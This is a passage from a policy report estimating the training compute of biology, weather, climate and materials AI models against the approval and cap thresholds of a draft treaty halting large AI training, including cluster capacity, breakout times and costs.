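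ESMFold2 combines the two approaches. Its developers kept ESMC's parameters fixed and trained a structure predictor on top, according to Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*. ESMFold2 can predict a structure from a single sequence, without a search for related proteins, because ESMC has already learned much of what the search would provide. *biological molecules as language* gives the combined model's size as 6.2 billion parameters, so the structure predictor has only about 200 million.

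A treaty would have to specify whether ESMFold2's total includes the 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP already spent on ESMC. Excluding earlier training would let a developer divide a large project into several smaller runs, each building on the last, but including it could add a large model's compute to the totals of hundreds of small projects that build on a model someone else trained. The draft by Scher and colleagues partly addresses this with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of pre-treaty models, but ESMFold2 is hard to classify because its developers trained new parameters and left the existing ones unchanged.

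### How fast the runs have grown

Epoch AI has also measured how quickly the largest biology runs have grown. It started with 361 models and had compute estimates for 163 of them, which it divided into 66 protein or DNA language models and 97 specialised models. In each group it kept only models that were among the four largest when they came out, which left 18 language models and 17 specialised ones. It then fitted a trend to each group, allowing the growth rate to change once.

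In both groups the best fit had fast early growth followed by a slowdown. The change came in May 2021 for language models, with an interval from December 2020 to October 2022. For specialised models it came in May 2022, with an interval from January 2020 to November 2022. After that, training computation grew by a factor of 3.7 a year for language models and 2.2 for specialised ones. Epoch AI repeated the analysis with only the single largest model at each date, and again with the ten largest:

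| Models kept at each date | Language models: growth per year | Specialised models: growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Largest 1 | 4.0× (2.0 to 7.5) | 2.3× (1.3 to 4.4) |
| Largest 4 | 3.7× (2.0 to 6.0) | 2.2× (1.1 to 7.4) |
| Largest 10 | 2.7× (0.7 to 8.3) | 4.3× (0.3 to 22) |

The result for language models is fairly stable, although its interval is wide. The result for specialised models is much weaker because it depends heavily on which models are included. When Epoch AI included the ten largest, specialised models appeared to grow faster than language models, and the interval ran from a steep decline to a 22-fold annual increase. Epoch AI notes that the top ten included models far from the frontier, which is a good reason to prefer the top four, but the finding still calls for caution.

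The slowdown is also uncertain. A trend with a change in growth rate fitted the data better than one with constant growth, but when Epoch AI resampled the data, the 90% intervals for the improvement in fit included zero in both groups. The dataset is also incomplete, especially before 2020, when it includes only models that became well known. Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely that it missed any run far above the trend, because expensive models attract attention.

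A slowdown would explain why an earlier estimate was so much higher. In early 2024, Epoch AI found that the compute used to train biological sequence models had grown by a factor of 8 to 10 a year over the previous six years, a period that included the boom before 2021. Villalobos and Atanasov (2025) describe the same rise and slowdown, but they use the same expanded dataset, so their work is not independent evidence.

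The wide intervals make forecasting difficult. AlphaFold 3 took about 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train in 2024. If the training compute of the largest structure predictors grew 2.2 times a year from there, it would reach the Strict Threshold in a little under four years. It would take 30 years at the low end of Epoch AI's interval and about 17 months at the high end.

Protein and genome language models may already have fallen behind their trend. If training computation had kept growing 3.7-fold a year, a model released a year after Evo 2 would have taken about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, but EDEN, published about a year later, took slightly less than Evo 2. One model can't establish a new trend, but a 2026 Epoch AI survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024 also found no sign of much larger runs. Where developers gave enough information to estimate training computation, it ranged from 10^17 to about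 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch AI thinks the supply of good data limits progress more than computation does. The survey can miss models that drug companies build for their own use and don't publish, a gap that a treaty would have to deal with.

### What the draft's thresholds would mean for biology

The draft treaty would not affect most biology research. AlphaFold 2, whose developers shared in a Nobel Prize, was trained with less than a third of 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the treaty would require approval. About one in five models in Epoch AI's 2026 survey was adapted from an existing model, most often ESM-2, the predecessor of ESMC. Adapting a model usually takes little computation.

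Much of the leading work in protein modelling has used training runs of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, the range that needs approval. By early 2024, more than a dozen biological sequence models were already in this range. The first version of Evo would have been just above the lower limit, at 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 took about 9 × 10^22.

ESM3, EDEN and the full Evo 2 would each have needed an exemption. Using 8-bit arithmetic would not have brought EDEN or Evo 2 below the cap, given the draft's rule for counting operations. All three are close to the cap, though, and an exemption with a ceiling of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have covered them.

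Their developers could also have trained versions with less compute. To stay within the cap, the Evo 2 team could have kept the model's size and used 4.1 trillion tokens instead of 9.3 trillion. Results from EDEN give some idea of how a cut like that would affect performance. Munsamy and colleagues measured how perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next DNA letter, fell as they used more compute. If their trend holds, cutting EDEN's training compute from 1.95 × 10^24 FLOP to 10^24 would raise its perplexity by only about 4%.

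A small change in perplexity can still matter to a biologist. At regular points during training, Munsamy and colleagues used EDEN to generate enzymes that insert DNA into a genome, then scored each enzyme by another model's confidence in its predicted structure. The share of enzymes with high scores kept rising until the end of the run. In their examples, an enzyme from the 5-trillion-token mark, when EDEN had used about 10^24 FLOP, scored 74 out of 100, and one from the 9-trillion-token mark scored 84. That comparison probably overstates how much the cap would reduce quality. Developers normally make smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of a run, which improves the finished model. EDEN was only halfway through that process at 5 trillion tokens, whereas a run planned to stop at 10^24 FLOP would have completed it.

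## How large are the training runs for weather, climate and materials models?

Scientists who build weather, climate and materials models would probably not need an exemption from the compute cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The largest complete weather training run with published details, for Nvidia's FourCastNet 3, took roughly 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about an eighth of the Strict Threshold and a twentieth of what the genome model Evo 2 took. A few weather models took more than 10^22 FLOP, so they would need approval. Europe's main operational AI forecasts come from models that took slightly less than that.

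### How a forecast model learns from past weather

Most weather models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Measurements from stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps, so ECMWF combines them with a physics-based model to produce a complete and consistent record, called a reanalysis. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues, 2026) uses about 350,000 hourly snapshots. Each snapshot has 71 variables, such as temperature and wind, at 721 × 1,440 points around the globe, for a total of about 74 million numbers.

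ECMWF trains its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), in two phases (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025, *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*). In the first phase, the model predicts a single six-hour step from two snapshots, as GraphCast does, and training compares its prediction with the ERA5 data. The computer adjusts the parameters 260,000 times, using 16 examples each time. In the second phase, the model continues from its own predictions, for one step at first and eventually for 12, so that it learns to cope with its own errors over a three-day forecast.

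The second phase uses recent data from ECMWF's daily forecasting, which also keeps the model up to date. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that a 2026 upgrade to ECMWF's physics-based system increased the older AIFS's errors in near-ground temperature by up to 20%. They removed most of the added error by training on data from the upgraded system. Weather services would have to keep making such updates during a halt. The draft treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training would allow them, since even a complete AIFS run takes less than a tenth of that.

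### From chips to FLOP

ECMWF introduced its current AI ensemble, AIFS ENS v2, on 12 May 2026. An ensemble is a set of forecasts that differ slightly, so that forecasters can see the range of likely weather. On the same day, ECMWF stopped running its experimental versions of GraphCast, FourCastNet, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora. The model's documentation, ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, says that training took about a week on 32 Nvidia GH200s. The GPU in a GH200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so at 40% utilisation the calculation is:

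32 chips × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × 604,800 seconds ≈ 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP

The assumed 40% is probably too high for a weather model. *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026) reports a test of another weather model on 16 GPUs of the same type in JUPITER, a German supercomputer. The GPUs sustained about 23% of their peak speed. At that rate, the AIFS run would have used only 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

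The same method, again with 40% utilisation, gives these estimates for other models:

| Model | Chips | Training time | Estimated FLOP | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTRA (2026) | H200s | 449 chip-hours | 6 × 10^20 | No approval needed |
| AIFS Single v1.1 (2025) | 64 A100s (inferred) | 3 days | 2.1 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
| GenCast (2023) | 32 TPU v5s | 5 days | 2.5 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
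| AIFS, first version (2024) | 64 A100s | 1 week | 4.8 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
| AIFS ENS v2 (2026) | 32 GH200s | 1 week | 7.7 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
| GraphCast (2022) | 32 TPU v4s | 4 weeks | 8.5 × 10^21 | Borderline |
| FGN (2025), each of 4 networks | TPU v5ps and v6es | 3 days | 0.8 to 1.6 × 10^22 | Borderline |
| HourGlass (2026) | 32 to 128 A100s (inferred) | 301 hours | 1.5 × 10^22 | Approval needed |
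| Pangu-Weather (2023), all 4 networks | 192 V100s | 16 days each | 5.3 × 10^22 | Approval needed |
| FourCastNet 3 (2025) | Up to 1,024 H100s | 101 hours | 1.2 × 10^23 | Approval needed |

TPUs are Google's AI chips, and the V100 is an Nvidia chip two generations older than the H100. GenCast and FGN are Google DeepMind ensemble models. *GenCast* (2023) used 40 years of ERA5 data, and the estimate for it assumes the faster version of the TPU v5. *AIFS* (2024) gives the hardware for the first version of ECMWF's model.

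GraphCast's training compute is so close to 10^22 FLOP that the choice of estimation method could decide whether it needed approval. Lam and colleagues put its training time at about four weeks on 32 TPUs, which *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026) identifies as TPU v4s. The figure in the table is based on the peak speed of those chips. *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (2026), which introduced ASTRA, counts the same run as 2,688 days on one V100, or 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP at the same utilisation. The true total is probably lower than either estimate, since *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that GraphCast uses its chips inefficiently.

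A treaty would also have to specify whether an ensemble counts as one training run or several. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, trained FGN's four networks independently, using about 490 chip-days for each, and then pooled their forecasts. Another ensemble, SFNO-BVMC, has 29 networks that each used about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. None of the 29 would need approval alone, but together they used 5.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The counting rule would affect only the paperwork, because even the combined totals are far below the Strict Threshold.

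Some developers could avoid the approval process with little loss in performance. *HourGlass* (2026) describes a model that fills in the hours between six-hourly forecasts. Its developers report that a third as much training in the final stage worked almost as well. Assuming four GPUs per computing node, as in ECMWF's runs, that change would have cut total training compute from 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to about 8.6 × 10^21.

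Counting operations gives a rough upper limit on the compute used to train Microsoft's Aurora. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024) describes a model with 1.3 billion parameters and more than a million hours of training data. If each of the roughly one million points on a quarter-degree grid were one token, a snapshot would take 6 × (1.3 × 10^9) × (1.04 × 10^6), or about 8 × 10^15 operations. One pass over a million snapshots would take about 8 × 10^21. This is an overestimate because Aurora groups neighbouring points into patches. Microsoft may have used the data more than once, but reaching the Strict Threshold would have taken over a hundred passes.

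### Why a few dozen chips are usually enough

The main reason is the limited supply of data. Subramanian and colleagues first trained models with 6 × 10^16 to 6 × 10^19 FLOP and found that accuracy improved predictably with compute. They used this trend to forecast the accuracy of two larger runs, of 3 × 10^20 and 2.25 × 10^21 FLOP, but both began to level off before reaching the forecast. The researchers suggest that the amount and resolution of the data may be the limit. ERA5 gains only 8,760 hourly snapshots a year, about 2.5% of the number they used, and consecutive snapshots are very similar.

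Yu and colleagues tested five weather models and seemingly found the opposite, that more data kept improving the results. For Aurora, a tenfold increase cut the error measure by a factor of 3.2. But they counted every example the model processed, including repeats, so the finding is partly about longer training. With a fixed amount of computation, longer training helped more than a larger network. GraphCast performed well even with a single processing layer, which suggests that six hours of weather is fairly simple to predict.

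FourCastNet 3 took a lot of compute because of how Nvidia trained it. The first FourCastNet took 16 hours on 64 A100s, according to *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (2026), or about 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP. FourCastNet 3 took around 260 times as much compute. Bonev, Kurth and colleagues trained it as an ensemble from the start (*FourCastNet 3*, 2025). In the main stage, the model produced 16 alternative forecasts for each of 16 examples, 256 in total, before each parameter update.

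That much computation may have been unnecessary. Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu (2026), in *U-Cast*, trained a model to make single forecasts first and introduced pairs of alternative forecasts only for the last 15% of the computation. Training the full ensemble took less than 12 H200 GPU-days, or about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. On average, it slightly outperformed GenCast when the researchers compared the two on a coarse grid with points about 170 kilometres apart. GenCast's own grid is six times finer, so the comparison doesn't prove that the method works at full detail.

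If a weather model ever needs an exemption, the most likely reason is a finer grid. ECMWF's physics-based system uses a grid of about a tenth of a degree, which has 6.25 times as many points as a quarter-degree grid. If compute grew in proportion to the number of points, training FourCastNet 3 at that resolution would take about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and shorter time steps or a larger network could push it over the cap. Training an AIFS ensemble at the same resolution would take only about 5 × 10^22 FLOP.

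A cap on individual runs is also a poor guide to how much computing a research project uses. Yu and colleagues used more than 430,000 GPU-hours for their experiments, nearly five times as many as the whole FourCastNet 3 run.

### ORBIT and the Frontier supercomputer

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has used far more chips than any of these projects. In *ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a climate model with 113 billion parameters on 49,152 AMD GPUs in the laboratory's Frontier supercomputer. Those GPUs have about the same combined peak speed as 9,500 H100s. The training data were 1.2 million snapshots from simulations by ten conventional climate models.

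This was a scaling demonstration, which measures how much faster training becomes as researchers add chips. They only need to run the machine long enough to time it. The size of a full training run also depends on how long it lasts, and for ORBIT the published details are enough to work that out. The GPUs sustained 684 × 10^15 operations a second, and one pass through the data took 0.8 hours:

(684 × 10^15) × 0.8 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 2.0 × 10^21 FLOP

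Wang and colleagues trained each version of the model for 2.5 passes over the data, so the largest took about 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP. That is less than the estimate for GraphCast, and the draft treaty would not require approval for a run of that size. The full run would take two hours at the speed of the demonstration.

The chips were also working at only about 7% of their peak speed. An inspector who knew that 49,152 GPUs had run for two hours and assumed 40% utilisation would estimate 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP and wrongly conclude that the run needed approval. Measured speeds also need care, because they depend on which parts of the work are counted. *AERIS* (2025), on a weather model from Argonne National Laboratory, distinguishes a sustained speed, which includes loading data and synchronising the chips, from a peak speed, which covers only the most intensive part of the work.

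It is unclear how much forecasters gained from the largest version of ORBIT. It learned faster than the small versions, but the published comparison with other forecasting systems used a version with only 115 million parameters.

The laboratory's next model, ORBIT-2, adds local detail to coarse climate data. In *ORBIT-2*, Wang, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested a version with 10 billion parameters on 32,768 GPUs, but reported accuracy only for versions with 9.5 million and 126 million parameters. Running the smallest version, Frontier averaged 2.5 millionths of a second per snapshot. At that speed, it would process all 367,920 global training examples in less than a second.

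These demonstrations matter more for breakout than for the cap. The 10-billion-parameter version ran at 1.8 × 10^18 operations a second. At that speed, a machine would reach the Strict Threshold in six and a half days. Oak Ridge could legally develop and test the software for such a run without completing one.

### Materials models

Materials models vary more in what they do. GNoME, described earlier, predicts whether a crystal is stable. Microsoft's MatterGen proposes new crystals with properties the user requests. Meta's UMA predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on each one, which lets researchers simulate how molecules and materials behave.

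UMA has the largest training set of the three. Meta trained it on 500 million atomic structures, as *UniFFBench* (2025) reports. Its largest version has 1.4 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million of them at a time. If an average structure has 100 atoms, the dataset contains 5 × 10^10 atoms. Treating each atom as a token gives:

6 × (5 × 10^7) × (5 × 10^10) = 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP for one pass through the data

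This estimate is much too low, because the network also computes how each atom interacts with its neighbours and reuses many of its parameters for every pair. If it uses each parameter 100 times per atom, the total rises to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Calculating the forces might double that to 3 × 10^21. A few passes through the data would bring the run close to 10^22, so UMA might need approval. Reaching the Strict Threshold would take more than 300 passes.

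The training runs for GNoME and MatterGen were probably smaller. Suppose a developer trained a network with 50 million parameters on 10 million crystals of 50 atoms each, used each parameter 100 times per atom and made 100 passes through the data. That run would take 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, well below the level that requires approval.

Materials runs have more room to grow than weather runs because chemists can always simulate more atoms, while nobody can produce another 40 years of past weather. *UniFFBench* notes that UMA's performance appears to depend heavily on large amounts of training computation. Meta has kept developing the model, and its paper, *UMA* (2025), now covers a later version, UMA 1.2.

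### Simulation as a separate cost

Much of the computing for materials models happens before training. Developers need the energy of each structure in the dataset, which they usually calculate with density functional theory, an approximate way of solving the quantum-mechanical equations for the electrons. With standard methods, doubling the number of atoms in a structure requires about eight times as much computation. Researchers often run these calculations on ordinary processors instead of AI chips.

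A rough calculation suggests that the simulations behind UMA could have taken far more computation than its training. If each of the 500 million structures took ten hours on one processor core, the total would be 5 billion core-hours. At 10 billion operations a second per core, that comes to:

(5 × 10^9) × 3,600 × 10^10 = 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP

This is 60 times the estimate for one pass of training. Both inputs are assumptions, and either could be wrong by a factor of several, but the simulations probably still used more compute than the training pass. Simulations also typically use 64-bit arithmetic. If a treaty counted each 64-bit operation as four 16-bit ones, the total would be 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, not far below the Strict Threshold.

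A cap on training FLOP would most likely exclude quantum simulations, because they solve equations and do not set the parameters of any model. Materials scientists could therefore keep producing better data during a halt, even if they could not train larger models. In a project like GNoME, which alternated between simulation and retraining, only the retraining would count toward the cap.

The distinction between simulation and training is harder to enforce when scientists run simulations on AI chips, as some now do. An inspector who multiplied the number of chips by the hours they ran would count a simulation as possible training, so a materials laboratory might have to show what its software was doing.

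It would be better for a cap to count the computation used to produce training data only when another AI model generates that data. Developers of general-purpose models can use one model to write training text for another, so a cap that ignored this step would let them move some of their computation outside the limit. But a rule that covered all data production would also count quantum simulations, which could push a project like UMA from the edge of the approval range to near the Strict Threshold.

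## Could scientific training fill frontier clusters?

At their present size and number, scientific training runs could not keep a frontier cluster busy. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could repeat all three published biology runs above 10^24 FLOP in about 37 hours, and the weather runs described earlier in under two hours. A long halt might change this, because biologists are collecting much more data, some protein models improve with more computation, and an exemption would give the owners of idle chips a reason to look for scientific work to run on them.

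### The gap in late 2026

Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, had the largest general-purpose training run with a public estimate. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 220 times as much as Evo 2 and 4,000 times as much as FourCastNet 3. Epoch AI's 2026 biology survey similarly found that the largest biology runs use about 100 times less compute than frontier runs. Larger general-purpose runs may exist, since AI companies usually keep their training compute secret.

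However, a developer may not need a run as large as Grok 4's to build a frontier model. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is only 44 times the compute used for Evo 2. These included some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only most of them, as a commenter pointed out in reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong.

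Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. The Chinese outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that since June the company has recommended starting regulation of large developers at 10^25 FLOP. That threshold is less than five times the compute used to train Evo 2. If algorithms keep improving, a scientific cluster could become dangerous in a breakout without growing.

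A halt could also let scientific models catch up. Without one, they fall further behind, because training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI (2026), compared with 3.7-fold for protein and genome language models. If a treaty froze general-purpose runs and exempt runs kept growing 3.7-fold a year from Evo 2's size, the exempt runs would reach 10^26 FLOP in about three years and Grok 4's size in a little over four. Biology models haven't grown that fast recently, but a halt might last decades, and even much slower growth would eventually close the gap.

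### Filling a cluster of 100,000 chips

In mid-2024, the leading data centres had about 100,000 H100-equivalents each, according to Epoch AI. (One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip.) At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size performs:

100,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP per second

It would therefore finish an Evo 2-sized run of 2.25 × 10^24 operations in about 16 hours and would need about 555 such runs to fill a year.

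The largest sites are now much bigger. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. Its later estimates for Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia imply a similar figure. *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts that site at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, and *Our latest work* gives this as 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. New Carlisle, an Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses, is slightly larger than Colossus 2 when ranked by electrical power.

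| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Time for one Evo 2-sized run | Such runs needed to fill a year | Time for one run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2's own cluster | 2,048 | 32 days | 11 | 3.9 years |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 20 hours | 450 | 36 days |
| Example cluster | 100,000 | 16 hours | 555 | 29 days |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 1.4 hours | 6,100 | 2.7 days |

All these times assume 40% utilisation. The last column shows that breakout time depends heavily on the size of the exempt cluster. A government that left the treaty with only Evo 2's cluster would need almost four years to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run, compared with a month on the example cluster.

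Even a very productive scientific community would struggle to fill the example cluster. The cluster could have trained all 1,196 biology models in the Epoch AI survey in 19 days if each had used as much computation as AlphaFold 3, and most of them certainly used less.

The 16-hour figure is also a measure of the cluster's capacity, and no developer could train Evo 2 that fast. In each training step, the chips divide up a batch of data, process it and combine their results. EDEN's batches had about 16.5 million tokens (letters of DNA), or roughly 16,000 for each of its 1,008 chips. If the same batch were split among 100,000 chips, each would get 165 tokens, and the chips would spend most of their time exchanging results. Developers can use larger batches, but beyond some point these add little to what the model learns from each step.

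In practice, scientists would therefore divide the cluster, which has room for 48 groups of 2,048 chips, each training its own model for a month or more. Sharing is already normal at large sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that a data centre can run many workloads in parallel or serve several users. A single run that occupied all 100,000 chips for three months would use about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 137 times as much as Evo 2 and far more than any other scientific training run.

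Both patterns would keep the chips in place for a breakout. But a divided cluster doesn't need fast links between groups of chips, and its operators would never have to make 100,000 chips work as one machine.

### Experiments and repeated runs

Final training runs are only part of a laboratory's computing. General-purpose developers also use a lot of compute on experiments to find the best training method before a large run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Scientific teams do the same on a smaller scale. The Evo 2 developers tested several data mixtures, and Yu and colleagues used 430,000 GPU-hours to compare weather models. That was a big project for weather research, but it would occupy 100,000 chips for only a little over four hours.

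If each project spent ten times as much computation on experiments as on its final run, fifty projects of Evo 2's size would fill the example cluster for a year. Eighteen would be enough if they also ran their chips at about 14% of peak speed, as Evo 2 seems to have done. Even under these generous assumptions, filling the cluster would take far more projects than have been published. ESM3 came out in 2024, Evo 2 in 2025 and EDEN in 2026, a rate of one a year. Drug companies may have trained others in private, but they would need to have trained a great many.

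Experiments could still become the main way for science to use a large cluster, because they are easy to add and none has to be large. A compute cap limits each run separately, so a laboratory could keep thousands of chips busy with runs of at most 10^24 FLOP. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) makes the same point about general-purpose developers, who can use bigger data centres for more experiments as well as bigger final runs.

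### What a year of runs would cost

According to Epoch AI, New Carlisle cost about $35 billion to build and has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. Horinger cost $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent. At those prices, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost between $5 billion and $7.9 billion. If the owner spread that over five years and paid 8 cents a kilowatt-hour for electricity, the cluster would cost roughly $1.1 billion to $1.7 billion a year, before staff and maintenance. Divided among 555 runs, that is about $2 million to $3 million each.

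Epoch AI gives a higher price, in the "high millions of dollars" for a run of 10^24 FLOP. At $8 million per 10^24 FLOP, an Evo 2-sized run would cost $18 million, and a year of such runs about $10 billion. Rental prices and low utilisation could explain much of the difference. At 14% of peak speed, Evo 2 would have needed 4.5 million chip-hours, which would cost $13.5 million at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour.

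Low utilisation reduces how much science a cluster does in a year but not its annual cost, so the annual cost is the better figure for judging demand. Keeping one cluster the size of 2024's leading ones busy with scientific training would cost more than a billion dollars a year, and Colossus 2 has 11 times that capacity.

### Would larger models be worth training?

Funders would pay that much only if larger models produced better science. In biology, Epoch AI thinks a shortage of data limits models more than a shortage of compute does. Some of the evidence from protein models supports this.

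ESM-2, the protein language model that biologists most often adapt, comes in sizes from 8 million to 15 billion parameters. ProteinGym, a benchmark introduced by Notin and colleagues in 2023, uses results from more than 200 laboratory experiments to test how well such models predict the effects of mutations on proteins. The correlation between ESM-2's predictions and the measurements rises with model size to 0.41 at 650 million parameters, then falls to 0.40 at 15 billion. One plausible reason is that ESM-2 learned to predict which amino acids appear in nature, and a model can get better at that without getting better at predicting laboratory results.

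Vieira, Handojo and Wilke found something similar in *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets* (2025). They used the internal representations of proteins from models of different sizes to predict the proteins' measured properties. Models with around 600 million parameters did almost as well as ESM-2 with 15 billion and ESMC with 6 billion, particularly when there were few measurements to learn from. Laboratories usually have few measurements, so many biologists have little reason to want a larger model.

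The best evidence on the other side comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained more than 300 models, with 3.5 million to 10.7 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 200 billion distinct tokens. When they repeated the standard protein database, models that predict the next amino acid soon improved less and less, and models that fill in hidden amino acids began to memorise the data. But the plateau came from that dataset, and adding more varied proteins from environmental samples, such as soil and seawater, avoided both problems.

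Cheng and colleagues also found that, for models that fill in hidden amino acids, the best way to use ten times as much computation was to train about six times as many parameters on only 70% more data. A shortage of data is therefore less of an obstacle to larger runs. If the trend held, a run with 100 times the computation of ESMC, which is a model of this type, would need about three times as much data.

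That much data may be available. Biohub trained ESMC on about 2.8 billion protein sequences, and its protein atlas covers 6.8 billion. But many of the additional sequences may be closely related to ones ESMC was trained on. ESMC's 6.2 trillion training tokens also already amount to about seven passes through its data, at an average of 300 amino acids per sequence. The projected model would have more than 200 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the largest model Cheng and colleagues tested.

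Laboratory tests of ProGen3, a family of protein models from the company Profluent, suggest that size can help. In *Scaling unlocks broader generation and deeper functional understanding of proteins* (2025), Bhatnagar and colleagues trained versions with up to 46 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens, then made some of the proteins the models had designed. The larger models produced viable proteins from a much wider range of families and improved more with further training on laboratory measurements. ESM-2's plateau therefore doesn't apply to all protein models. Size seems to help more with inventing varied proteins than with scoring mutations in known ones.

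Still, neither ProGen3 nor ESMFold2 is evidence that biology needs frontier clusters. Training ProGen3 took less than 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP, since that figure counts every parameter for every token and the model uses only some of its parameters at a time. The language model behind ESMFold2 took 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about a quarter of the Strict Threshold. Biohub researchers used ESMFold2 to design small proteins that attach to five targets in cancer and immunology, and between 36% and 88% of the designs worked in laboratory tests, depending on the target.

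Biohub also reports that ESMFold2 "consistently improves with more compute", referring to compute used to make predictions with the model rather than to train it. Users can run the finished model many times on the same structure and keep the prediction with the highest confidence score. That could use a lot of chips, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already lets people run existing models, so this use needs no exemption.

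Genome models have more room to grow, because there is more DNA to train on. Developers of text models often use a rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, from Hoffmann and colleagues' *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Applied to Evo 2's 9.3 trillion tokens, it gives a model with 465 billion parameters and a run of:

6 × (465 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than ten times the compute of the real run, with no new data. The same calculation for 6.8 billion proteins of 300 amino acids each gives only about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Nobody has shown that the rule holds for DNA, much of which is repetitive, so the DNA figure is only a rough estimate of how much compute training on the data could use.

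It is less clear whether the larger genome model would be worth the money. The trend Munsamy and colleagues measured for EDEN implies that 100 times as much computation would lower its perplexity by about 24%, though the trend may not hold that far. A run of that size would occupy the example cluster for 57 days. Biologists might get better enzymes from the larger model, but nobody knows how much better.

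Weather models have the firmest limit on growth because the record of past weather grows slowly. The larger runs by Subramanian and colleagues levelled off at around a thousandth of the size of Evo 2. Materials models have more room to grow, but much of the extra computation would go into simulations, which a cap on training would not restrict.

### New money for biological data

If data is the main limit, paying for more data is the way to create demand for computation. In October 2026, Biohub and its partners announced $1.8 billion for data, which they call the largest coordinated commitment of its kind. They want to build models that predict how any cell responds to a drug or other intervention.

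The total in Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) overstates the new money because it includes more than $500 million for the value of datasets and repositories that the US government has already paid for through the National Institutes of Health. The Department of Energy will contribute another $500 million or more over five years. Biohub is providing $500 million, of which $400 million will go to technology for measuring and engineering cells. Google DeepMind, Meta and the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs are together adding $300 million.

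Little of this is likely to pay for large training runs. Even if the Department of Energy spent its whole contribution of $100 million a year on computing, it would cover only 6% to 9% of the example cluster's cost. The money also has to cover laboratory measurements, imaging and modelling.

The programme could have a larger effect later. It will pay for microscopes that can image millions to billions of cells in living tissue, and images supply far more data than protein sequences. Training one model on images, sequences and cell responses together could plausibly take 10^25 FLOP or more. It is too early to know whether the extra data will contain enough new information to justify that much compute, since neighbouring images, like consecutive hours of weather, may be very similar.

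Biologists may also get much of what they want from general-purpose models. In their papers, they now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Much of that use is for writing, coding and reading the literature, which a protein model can't do. During a halt, researchers could keep using existing language models for this work. Some who had been counting on better ones might turn to larger scientific models instead.

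### Demand created by the exemption itself

All of these estimates are based on what scientists want today, when chips are expensive and general-purpose AI attracts most of the money. A halt would change both conditions. If scientific models were the only large models anyone could legally train, companies with chips, engineers and investors would have a strong reason to start developing them.

A halt would free a very large supply of chips. Just a tenth of Colossus 2 could complete about 610 Evo 2-sized training runs a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

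The draft treaty lets companies go on serving existing models to customers, so some of the chips that now train models would move to that work rather than sit idle. The faster commercial use grew, the less the price of computing would fall, and a company that could earn more from customers would have no reason to give its chips to biologists. The incentive to train scientific models would be strongest in the first years of a halt, when the most chips would be idle.

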